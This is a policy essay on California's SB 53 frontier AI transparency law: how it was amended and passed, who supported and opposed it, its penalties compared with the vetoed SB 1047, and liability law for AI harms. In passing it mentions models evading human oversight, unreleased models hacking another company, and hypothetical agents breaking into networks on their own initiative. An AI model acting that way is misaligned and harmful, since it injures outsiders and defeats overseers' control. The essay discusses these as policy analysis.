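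Some of the September changes made the bill stronger. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold, which the July text exempted entirely, now had to publish a short report with each new model and report incidents. Large developers had to review their frameworks every year. The July text required a developer to write, implement and publish its protocol, and the final text also requires the developer to comply with it and makes failure to comply grounds for a fine.

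### Who asked for the cuts

According to the September analysis, the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. At the 11 September hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener told members that he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration". Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the last amendments resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and others. So the governor's staff took part before the bill reached his desk. Wiener, Billen and the committee did not say who had asked for any particular cut.

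The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wrote jointly that they appreciated the latest changes but would oppose the bill unless the legislature amended it further. They had worried about trade secrets and security. The legislature made the internal assessments confidential, but the groups still argued that hackers might steal the summaries from the state and that sending them every three months was unnecessary.

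The same groups wanted 60 days to correct mistakes and complained that a company could now pay $1 million for a paperwork error. They had a point, since the rewrite had removed the July text's milder treatment of such errors. If the lower maximum penalty was a concession to them, it did little to meet their September requests.

The higher revenue threshold is the hardest change to explain. The joint letter objected to any revenue test because small developers can also build dangerous models, and it quoted the working group's warning in support. Anthropic's published proposal had used $100 million. The change to $500 million would have suited a developer with revenue between the two figures, but there is no public sign that one requested it. Wiener told the committee, in general terms, that he did not want to place the same obligations on start-ups as on Google, Meta or OpenAI.

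Cost may also have played a part. The state Department of Justice, which the attorney general heads, expected to need eight more staff and about $2 million a year to run the earlier version, and said it could not absorb the expense, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025). The final bill moved incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services and removed the attorney general's rulemaking power. Legislators did not publicly link these changes to the cost.

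Billen also told the committee that the last amendments brought the bill closer to the working group's advice. They did so for smaller developers, which the group had warned could be risky and which the bill now covered to some extent. But the amendments moved away from the group's advice on audits, as the committee's own analysis acknowledged. They also raised the revenue test, although the group had advised against relying on company size, and moved the incident definitions away from the group's model, which included near misses.

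The vice chair, Diane Dixon, asked why the large platforms had taken no position on the bill. Wiener replied that he could not speak for them. Anthropic was the only leading developer that had registered its support. Other developers may have pressed their views through trade associations or in private meetings with the governor's staff, but the hearing did not establish whether they had.

The committee approved the bill 12–1. The Assembly passed it 59–7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 29–8 on 13 September, according to the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025). (The Senate Rules Committee's analysis gives the Assembly vote as 45–7, an early count.) Both majorities exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, which SB 1047 had missed in the Assembly. But the disclosure duties had ended the bill's unanimous support. In May, every senator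 had voted for the earlier version except three who did not vote, so at least five of the eight who voted no in September had supported it.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. His press release called it "first-in-the-nation frontier AI safety legislation" (quoted in Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025).

### The law as signed

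The official text is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), whose disclosure rules form the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Some accounts of the bill are wrong because they describe an earlier draft. For example, the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* gives fines of up to $10 million for repeated violations, but the statute's limit is $1 million per violation, whether first or repeated. The statute also does not require developers to hire an auditor. Even the Senate Rules Committee's analysis of the final bill reprints statements from the bill's author and sponsors that the attorney general could redefine which developers are covered, a power the final bill no longer contained.

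**The frontier AI framework** applies to large frontier developers. It must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, most of which fall into four groups:

- *Finding danger:* the thresholds for deciding that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the use of outside evaluators.
- *Responding to it:* the safeguards that follow from the results, and how the company reviews them before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company.
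- *Security and incidents:* protection for unreleased model weights, and the handling of critical safety incidents.
- *Internal use:* the risks from models working inside the company, including a model that gets around human oversight.

The other subjects are recognised standards, internal governance, and when and how the company updates the framework. It seems that a company that never used outside evaluators could meet the requirement on outside evaluation by stating that it doesn't use them.

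Every frontier developer must publish a **transparency report** before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way for the public to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It may put all this in a system card, the technical document that companies already publish with new models, so a company that was already writing thorough ones would have to change little.

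The July text would have required a developer to disclose its reasoning for releasing a model, the limits of its tests, how long outside evaluators had access, and whether it restricted what they could say in public. Those details help readers judge whether to trust an evaluation, but developers may now leave them out.

A company may black out only what it must in either document to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as it can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. The trade groups wanted an outright exemption for confidential information, which would have left readers unable to tell that anything was missing.

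**Incident reports** go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also houses California's cybersecurity centre. They are due within 15 days of the developer discovering the incident. A report gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use, and the developer can amend it as it learns more. A developer that sends the 24-hour alert for an imminent danger must still file the ordinary report.

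Members of the public may also report incidents, as the working group recommended, but the office has to review only the developers' reports. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly summary that combines the reports and names no company. The United States Studies Centre is therefore also wrong to write that companies' incidents will be "disclosed to the public".

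**Summaries on internal use** cover risks that arise before a model's release. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before selling access to it, and the model could be stolen or evade its supervisors before any transparency report exists. Large developers must therefore send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they give the office written notice of another reasonable schedule. The law does not separately require the assessments, so how often they happen depends on what the developer has promised in its framework.

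**The ban on misleading statements** applies to materially false or misleading claims by any frontier developer about the catastrophic risks of its models or how it manages them. Large developers are also barred from misleading people about whether they comply with their own frameworks. An exception added in September exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This is sensible in a field where honest tests often turn out to be wrong, though it gives the state more to prove. Smaller developers face no fine for breaking this ban or any of their other duties under the act.

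The duty to follow the framework makes a company's own promises legally binding. Suppose a framework states that the company will not release a model that passes a certain test for biological weapons knowledge until two named safeguards are in place. If the company releases the model with only one, it has violated the statute, even if nobody is harmed. If the framework states only that the company "will consider appropriate safeguards", the attorney general would struggle to show a violation. The company can also replace the specific promise with the vague one if it publishes a justification, which the act does not allow the state to reject.

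**The power to accept federal rules** covers only incident reporting in the statute, though the Assembly committee's September analysis describes it more broadly, as a way for federal rules to count as compliance with the bill. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and need not report to California at all if the federal rule does not require it. If the developer then fails to meet the federal standard, it violates the Californian act, so a company that chose to follow voluntary federal guidance could face a Californian fine for departing from it. The act provides no such federal substitute for the framework, the transparency report or the summaries on internal use.

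The act does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A military contract that required secrecy about a model, for example, might excuse the developer from publishing a report on it. This exception could matter as the government buys more from the companies the law covers.

The disclosure duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The legislature set no start date for CalCompute, the part of the bill that had attracted the least opposition, and made it conditional on funding in a later budget.

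## Why SB 53 won support that SB 1047 had lacked

SB 53 had a wider range of supporters than SB 1047 and less vocal opponents. Google, Meta and OpenAI had each written to Wiener against SB 1047, but none of them registered opposition to SB 53. However, only one leading AI developer endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and the main technology trade associations still objected to it.

### The two coalitions

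In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 39 supporters of SB 1047. Most were AI safety groups, small technology firms or investors. The Californian branch of the Service Employees International Union was the only union, and no organisation on the list worked mainly on children's welfare.

In September 2025 the same Assembly committee listed 54 supporters of SB 53, counting Encode's three entries as one. The California Federation of Labor Unions and a council of iron workers had joined the service employees. Common Sense Media, which advises families on media and technology, also supported the bill, as did ParentsTogether Action, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Parents Television and Media Council. Oakland Privacy, which had offered to support SB 1047 only with amendments, gave SB 53 its full support. The University of California did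 too, and it had a direct interest because the bill named it as the preferred home for CalCompute. A second list, from the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), adds the California Democratic Party and the Little Hoover Commission, an independent state oversight body.

The parents' groups are the most surprising new supporters, because SB 53 has no rules on children's use of AI. California regulated chatbots for minors in a separate law that autumn. According to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, more than 20 technology and youth safety groups wrote to Newsom that children would be safer today if social media had started with basic guardrails like these. This argument for regulating early would have applied equally to SB 1047. The groups may have joined because the sponsors recruited more widely, or because parents had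 become more worried about AI.

The list of opponents shrank from 21 organisations to nine, all of which had also opposed SB 1047.

| Organisation | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, Computer & Communications Industry Association, Insights Association | Opposed | Opposed unless amended |
| Silicon Valley Leadership Group, Chamber of Progress, Consumer Technology Association, Los Angeles County Business Federation | Opposed | Opposed |
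| BSA (software companies) | Opposed unless amended | Opposed |
| Eleven others, including the National Federation of Independent Business and the Civil Justice Association of California | Opposed | Not listed |
| California Life Sciences | Opposed unless amended | Not listed |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation (digital rights) | Would support if amended | Not listed |

Several of the groups that dropped out had little to do with frontier AI. They represented land title companies, fuel retailers and suppliers of traffic barricades, and may have simply added their names to a Chamber of Commerce campaign in 2024. The Civil Justice Association's absence is more informative because the group campaigns to limit lawsuits. It opposed SB 1047, which included new damages and large penalties, but did not register opposition to SB 53, which created no new liability.

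The Chamber of Commerce and its allies had softened their position before the September cuts. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded them as "opposed unless amended" in July 2025, before the committee added the audit requirement. Removing audits and narrowing the incident definitions did not win these groups' support, or even their neutrality.

The lists do not fully show who supported or opposed the bills. The Assembly committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments. The Chamber of Progress, for example, was still criticizing a $100 million threshold for computing costs that the bill no longer contained. The Senate's list, dated 9 September, leaves out Anthropic, which had announced its endorsement the day before. The June 2024 list leaves out Google, Meta and OpenAI, although all three opposed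 SB 1047 in letters.

### What each company wanted

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the final amendments. It praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Anthropic said it already published the kind of documents the bill required, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices. It preferred federal rules, but did not want to wait for Congress to agree on them.

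Anthropic also wanted a stronger law. It warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, and asked for more detail about developers' tests and for regulators to be able to update the rules. The legislature had just cut provisions on the last two points, so Anthropic probably didn't prompt those cuts. SB 53 only partly meets Anthropic's 2024 objection to relying on disclosure alone, because the state can fine a company for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one.

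OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Chris Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, made the request in a letter to Newsom on 11 August, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. OpenAI would have qualified almost at once, because it had announced the week before that it would sign the European code and was already working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test its models for national security risks.

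The proposal would have defeated much of SB 53's purpose. Senator Scott Wiener's office pointed out in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that European rules let companies give their safety plans to a government agency privately, while SB 53 requires companies to publish them. A company that signed the European code could have met California's requirements without publishing anything. The final law accepts federal standards only for incident reports and does not accept European standards.

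Lehane argued that national agencies, unlike a state, could run tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. That is true, but SB 53 did not call for California to test models. Lehane also warned against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation", referring to the state's environmental review law, which critics blame for delaying construction. He argued that Chinese companies would ignore state rules while their American competitors struggled with inconsistent ones.

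OpenAI spoke more favorably of SB 53 after it became law. Lehane wrote in a LinkedIn post that the company had "worked to improve" it. In August 2026, after two of its unreleased models had hacked another company, OpenAI called the law an "important foundation for frontier AI safety", according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that the company did not support the bill until after Newsom signed it.

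Meta also waited until after the signing, when a spokesperson told KQED that the law was "a positive step" towards balanced regulation. Google registered no position. Elon Musk's company xAI had supported SB 1047, according to Astral Codex Ten's account of that campaign, but it is on neither list of SB 53's supporters.

The two bills were closer in company endorsements than their reputations suggest. SB 1047 had xAI's support and Anthropic's cautious approval, while SB 53 had Anthropic's full support. The bills differed more in the public opposition they faced. The Nation (2024) reported in mid-August 2024 that Google and Meta had taken unusually strong positions against SB 1047, while other companies let trade associations speak for them. In 2025, nearly all the public objections to SB 53 came from trade associations.

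### The trade groups and investors

In 2024 the Chamber of Commerce's coalition complained that under SB 1047 developers would face "harsh penalties, including potential criminal liability" and might have to pay for "failing to foresee and block any harmful use of their models by others". The risk of criminal liability came from a perjury provision that Wiener later removed.

By September 2025 the Chamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association had much smaller objections. In their joint letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, they still wanted the law to "focus on model risk, not developer size", to exempt trade secrets, and to give companies "at least a 60 day right to cure" before a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". They also argued that a developer should have no duties over a model that an unrelated company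 had substantially changed, and that one industry didn't need special whistleblower rules because existing law already protected employees who reported illegal acts.

The letter accepted that AI models could be capable of catastrophic harm, but the Chamber of Progress called many of the risks speculative and described a model evading human control as "highly abstract". It also objected to the burden on start-ups, while the Chamber of Commerce's group made the opposite objection, that the bill did too little about small developers.

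Investors were among SB 1047's loudest critics. The start-up investor Y Combinator and more than 130 founders warned that the bill's "vague language" could "kill California tech", according to The Markup (2024). Neither Y Combinator nor the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz appears among SB 53's registered opponents, though Andreessen Horowitz still disliked the law. *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime* quotes its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, as saying that states should target harmful uses and "not dictate how technologists build technology". McCune thought the law put start-ups at a disadvantage, which seems inconsistent with the text, since it exempts smaller developers from the main duties and the fines.

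### Legal demands on a sponsor

In August 2025, while SB 53 was still under negotiation, a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home at dinnertime to serve him a subpoena from OpenAI demanding documents. Calvin was by then general counsel of Encode, which had three full-time employees and was one of the bill's three sponsors. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode itself, as Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*.

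The subpoenas came out of Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's nonprofit mission and governance, in which Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI asked for documents about any role Musk had played in founding Encode, and about contacts with Musk and with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Calvin answered that no such documents existed, according to an account thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #15*. OpenAI also asked for all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53.

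Calvin accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a normal way to gather information in a lawsuit. He said that Encode's support for Musk, together with funding it had not "fully disclosed", raised legitimate questions about whether OpenAI's competitors were behind it. Encode denied that Musk funded it and refused to hand over any documents. Calvin said that, as of 10 October, OpenAI had not responded to the refusal.

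Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about money, but it accounts for the request about SB 53 only if OpenAI suspected a competitor of promoting the bill, and the company offered little evidence for that. OpenAI's interest in its critics extended beyond the bill. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that also supported SB 53, received a similar subpoena, which he said amounted to a demand for a list of everyone the group had spoken to about OpenAI's corporate restructuring. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that there were many productive ways to engage with a bill like SB 53.

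Encode kept sponsoring the bill despite the subpoenas. Calvin told Goldman that he had held back most of the story from the public until the signing because he did not want a fight between Encode and OpenAI to distract from the bill's merits, so legislators cast their final votes before hearing his full account of OpenAI's conduct.

### Weighing the explanations

Reduced legal liability best explains why opposition weakened. SB 53 dropped SB 1047's safety duty and the state's claim to damages, and Senator Scott Wiener's office stressed that the new bill created no new liability for harm. The Chamber of Commerce's complaints shifted from criminal liability to paperwork errors, and the Civil Justice Association was absent from the opposition, which both support this explanation. The sponsors also described SB 53's requirements as "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing",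 according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses. But Wiener had also presented SB 1047 as writing companies' existing promises into law, and that did not persuade Google, Meta or OpenAI.

Lower costs do not explain why a company would actively support the bill. A developer that already publishes its safety plans benefits from a legal duty to keep doing so only if the duty also applies to other developers.

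Anthropic said it supported SB 53 because the law would bind its competitors. Without the law, it argued, AI companies could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" as they competed. The same reasoning should have appealed to other companies that published safety plans, yet OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not endorse the bill, so the motive may have been real for Anthropic but not common in the industry.

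A less flattering explanation is that large companies want rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, raised this possibility about OpenAI's 2026 request for more regulation in an interview for *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He added that the new protections might be needed anyway. This explanation fits SB 53 poorly because the law places only light duties on smaller developers. In 2025 OpenAI had urged the state to spare them, arguing that "large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot."

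In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 could cite prominent academics. CalChamber (2024) publicised letters against the bill from researchers at seven University of California campuses, the University of Southern California and Stanford, and Fei-Fei Li also opposed it. A year later, Li had co-led the governor's expert report on which Wiener based SB 53, and the University of California was a registered supporter of the bill. Even the trade groups quoted the report when they argued that the bill should follow it more closely.

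SB 53's use of the expert group's recommendations probably mattered most to Newsom, who had chosen the experts. It also made the bill easier for Anthropic to defend, and the company's endorsement cited the group's "trust but verify" principle. The group supported outside checks, but lawmakers still dropped the bill's audit requirement.

**Avoiding something stricter.** SB 53 looked mild beside New York's RAISE Act, which was awaiting Governor Hochul's decision and at that point carried penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, predicted that Newsom's signature would make it politically easier for Hochul to sign too, and thought she might bring the two laws closer together. Of the 1,102 AI bills it counted in 2025, only a dozen, in nine states, dealt with AI safety, so a patchwork of safety laws was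 still mostly hypothetical.

OpenAI and Meta may have preferred no state law but, once California had a mild one, seen an advantage in other states copying it. The timing of their support fits this explanation. OpenAI spent the summer asking for a way to comply without following California's rules. It began promoting what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become a national standard, only after SB 53 became law. Meta also praised the law only after Newsom signed it. The explanation fits Anthropic less well, because it endorsed the bill while Newsom could still have vetoed it.

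People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that companies should disclose what they know. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI research company Elicit, welcomed SB 53 because it would provide evidence for better policy. Stuart Russell, who believes AI could cause a catastrophe in the near future, also backed it. But Elicit and Russell had supported SB 1047 too, so their support for SB 53 does not show that disclosure won anyone over.

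The votes only partly support this explanation. Opposition in the Senate hardly changed between the two final texts. In the Assembly, votes against fell from 16 to seven, although the 2024 election replaced some members between the two votes.

Public opinion cannot account for the difference either, because SB 1047 was already popular. In a CalMatters opinion piece (2024), a supporter of the bill cited polling in which 82 percent of California voters backed its core provisions and nearly nine in ten said it was important for the state to regulate AI safety. Support in such polls depends heavily on how the question describes the bill, but these figures give no reason to think that voter opposition hurt SB 1047.

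Lobbying records are less conclusive. Ghaffary reported that OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on SB 1047, but registration does not show how hard a firm lobbied or what it asked for. OpenAI's letter of August 2025 is a reason not to read too much into the quieter campaign over SB 53. The company was not on the committee's list of opponents, but it had asked the governor directly for an exemption that would have covered its own models.

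## What was given up with liability and the safety duty

Wiener dropped SB 1047's liability provisions and nearly all its rules on how developers must behave. The vetoed bill would have required developers to act safely, whereas SB 53 requires them to describe what they do and follow that description.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing catastrophe | Duty to take reasonable care | Duty to follow the developer's own framework |
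| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained | Allowed, unless the framework rules it out |
| Shutdown | Developer had to be able to stop training and every copy it controlled | No requirement |
| Protection against theft | Required before training began | Developer describes how it secures unreleased weights |
| What the attorney general can read | Full safety plan, on request | Published version |
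| Court order before any harm | Available | Act provides only for fines |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the training run's computing cost, or 30% for a later violation | $1 million per violation |
| Damages claimed by the state | Available | None |

The shutdown rule disappeared most completely. A framework must cover ten subjects, and the ability to stop a model is not one of them, although a developer could mention it when describing how it would respond to an incident. State officials also lost a way to check what companies leave out, since SB 53 gives the state no authority to review redactions, as the San Francisco Public Press pointed out. The attorney general might still obtain the redacted passages in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to sue.

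### What the penalties were worth

If a developer spent $1 billion on the computing power to train a model and then committed a violation that injured somebody, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $100 million, or $300 million for a later violation. Under SB 53 the maximum is $1 million per violation.

How much either sum would hurt a company depends on its revenue. The table starts with $500 million, the revenue above which a company counts as a large frontier developer, and adds two higher figures for illustration.

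| Annual revenue | SB 53, one violation | SB 1047, first violation | SB 1047, later violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 0.2% | 20% | 60% |
| $5 billion | 0.02% | 2% | 6% |
| $50 billion | 0.002% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes and $100 million in less than 18 hours. SB 1047's penalty would have been a much greater threat to a start-up with rich investors and few customers than to Google. The bill's other remedies probably mattered more for the biggest companies, because damages had no upper limit and a court order could have delayed an important release.

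Tying the penalty to training cost would also have meant a smaller penalty for a developer that found a cheaper way to train an equally dangerous model.

SB 53 is stricter in one respect. It lets the state immediately fine a developer for publishing a misleading account of its tests, even if nobody was hurt or endangered. In such a case under SB 1047, the developer would have risked a court order but not the percentage penalty.

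The San Francisco Public Press divided SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million by 50 victims to get $20,000 per life. That figure is misleading because the fine punishes a failure to disclose, to report or to follow a framework, rather than the deaths themselves, and the victims' families could still sue for their own losses. It is more troubling that a developer whose model caused 50 deaths might owe the state nothing if it had published everything required and kept its promises.

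Alexandra Tsalidis, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with risks to civilization, told the newspaper that even a low fine sends a message. Without any financial penalty, she said, companies would have "absolutely no reason to comply". The newspaper put the combined market value of the five companies it expected the law to cover at nearly $5.7 trillion in 2025, so a low fine would have to influence them through their reputations.

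### What ordinary law still covers

Anyone harmed by an AI model can still sue for negligence. Product liability law focuses on the product rather than the developer's conduct. A maker may owe compensation for a defective design or a missing warning, in some cases even if it was careful.

Courts first have to decide whether an AI system counts as a product. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let a product liability claim proceed against the developer of a chatbot that had allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. The court accepted that the app could be a product, and the claims concerned its design rather than the words it produced. The ruling did not decide whether the developer was liable. It also involved a user of the app, whereas a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never used the model.

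The case for relying on ordinary law is that it adapts without a new statute. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that the common law, which judges develop case by case, is "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Ohm thought state injury law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could make AI companies accountable. Compensation also grows with the harm, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the result as a direct financial incentive to find risks and build protections before release.

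The Trump administration has adopted a version of this argument. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. At the same hearing, Ohm urged Congress to go beyond existing law and make AI developers strictly liable.

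There are good reasons to doubt that existing law is enough, the most basic being that causation is hard to prove. If terrorists consulted a chatbot while making a weapon, the victims' lawyers would have to show what the chatbot provided beyond textbooks and search engines, and that better safeguards would have stopped the attack. Causation is harder to prove with an AI agent, which carries out a series of actions on a user's behalf. The developer trained it, a business may have adapted it, a user gave it instructions, and the damage may have come from its hundredth action. The defendants would also hold most of the records.

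Developers have another defense when a criminal is involved. Courts are reluctant to make a company pay for somebody else's crime unless the crime was foreseeable and the company's carelessness made it more likely. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said it "remains unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) found few precedents on either question, or on how careful developers have to be.

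California's courts also usually reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. Suppose a gang used a model from Larkmoor, an invented developer, to wreck the control systems of several ports. The port operators could claim for their damaged systems, but a shop that lost a month's sales because its goods were stuck at sea probably could not.

The law has another gap when agents cause harm on their own initiative. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when no person wanted the break-in. Stanciuc reports that the law professor Gabriel Weil, a prominent advocate of AI liability, fears that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that nobody would have to answer for it. Negligence law only partly closes this gap. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework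 if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that an agent will harm outsiders. A developer that took every sensible precaution would owe the victim nothing. California's AB 316 stops a developer from using the model's autonomy as a defense, but the victim still has to prove that the developer was careless.

Lawsuits cannot remedy the largest harms, which Weil calls "practically non-compensable" in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). Human extinction is the extreme case, but a disaster that killed a million people would also produce a judgment that no company could pay and no insurer would cover. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* explains that this weakens deterrence because once the possible damages exceed everything a company has, it has no financial reason to care whether the disaster might be ten times worse.

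Weil's remedy is punitive damages in smaller cases. If an accident did limited harm but could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would charge the company for the risk as well as the harm. Suppose an agent broke into a laboratory's network and cost it $2 million, and experts agreed that the incident had a 1 percent chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. A company worth $50 billion could never pay the other $450 billion. On a simple version of the proposal, the punitive award would be 1 percent of that unpayable amount, or $4.5 billion.

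The Institute for Law & AI argues that state courts could make this change without legislation, even in cases of ordinary negligence. That would stretch the law a long way, because the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and $4.5 billion is 2,250 times $2 million. The calculation also depends on an estimate of a disaster that did not happen, and experts would not agree on the 1 percent figure.

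Weil seems to have become less hopeful about existing law. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an undated episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Weil presented negligence, product liability and strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities as a framework that could adapt to AI without new legislation. By October 2026, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) was proposing three changes to the law.

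Congress could also override ordinary state injury law. An analysis published by the Senate Commerce Committee argued that a 2025 proposal to stop states from regulating AI would have blocked wrongful death suits too, because the Supreme Court treats injury law as a form of regulation.

### How a published framework would count in court

SB 53 gives victims no new right to sue, but the documents it requires would be obvious evidence in a negligence case.

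A published framework helps a developer defend against a negligence claim if the developer followed it. Juries judge ordinary care partly by what comparable companies do, and that comparison is easier now that every large developer must publish a framework. A developer whose tests were as thorough as its competitors' can argue that it acted as a reasonable company would. That argument is persuasive but not conclusive, because a whole industry can be careless.

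Plaintiffs can use the same document against a developer that ignored it. A developer that named a danger threshold for hacking will find it hard to claim later that nobody could have expected its model to hack anything. Jurors will also understand a broken promise more easily than a dispute about testing methods. If Larkmoor had promised in its framework to withhold any model whose safeguards its testers could bypass in a few hours, the port operators' lawyers would read the jury that promise along with the testers' March memo.

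California law might give the port operators a further advantage. Breaking a statute can create a presumption of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed. Departing from a framework violates SB 53, so the operators could argue that Larkmoor's breach triggers the presumption. Larkmoor would reply that the legislature passed a disclosure law and left enforcement to the attorney general. I expect courts to take some time to settle this.

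SB 1047 would have partly settled this question by requiring courts to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan, which would have given developers a reason to write strong plans. Under SB 53, a vague plan is safer for the developer, though victims could compare it with a competitor's more detailed framework.

### Disclosure first, or liability first

The governor's veto was one reason supporters of SB 53 started with disclosure, and the need for evidence was another. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, described its requirements to the San Francisco Public Press as "evidence-generating policy" that would help legislators target later rules. Disclosure would also help courts, which can hardly judge what a careful developer does until developers publish their practices.

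But SB 1047 would have produced the same evidence, because it also required published safety plans and incident reports, along with annual audits. The wish for evidence explains why SB 53 contains disclosure duties but not why it lacks the duty of care. The better defense is political, since Newsom had vetoed the stronger bill and a disclosure law in 2025 was worth more than a safety duty that might never pass. Wiener added at the September hearing that if the state did nothing and something went badly wrong, the reaction could stifle innovation far more.

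Critics reply that disclosure lets companies write their own rules, so a developer with a weak framework can fully comply with the law. Publishing that framework may lead to stronger safeguards through embarrassment, customers' choices or later legislation, but none of these is certain. A developer can also honestly disclose a serious risk and take it anyway.

Scholars who favor liability think it avoids this problem without requiring officials to know which precautions are right. A rule that specifies a test goes out of date when somebody invents a better one. A company that expects to pay for disasters has a reason to adopt the better test at once, and it knows its models better than a regulator does. But the incentive depends on the company believing it would lose in court, and the problems of causation and precedent give it reason to think it might not.

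Dean Ball takes the case for liability seriously without fully endorsing it. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball compares advocates of AI liability with earlier reformers of injury law, who also believed they were doing good, but concedes that the advocates of AI liability have a point. As companies let AI make larger decisions, Ball asks whether users, including small businesses with no technical expertise, should bear all the risk.

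One argument against SB 1047's liability provisions concerns open models. A company that publishes its weights earns little from the copies and does not control what other people do with them. Even a small chance of a penalty based on training cost, plus unlimited damages, might have persuaded such a company to keep its weights private. Researchers and start-ups that depend on open models would then have lost the most. The August 2024 amendments reduced this risk by requiring that the original model had caused or materially enabled the harm, but a cautious company might not have wanted to test that wording in court.

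The other argument is that the bill added little to existing law, since reasonable care was already the test for negligence. Anthropic partly agreed when it described the bill as clarifying that law. If so, it is hard to see how liability under the bill could have been ruinous. The opponents who feared ruin were objecting mainly to the state as a plaintiff, because it could have sued over an imminent threat without a victim able to pay for years of litigation. That power and the ban on dangerous releases were the main losses from the veto. Victims' own claims for compensation are much the same as they would have been under SB 1047.

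### Bills to restore or limit liability

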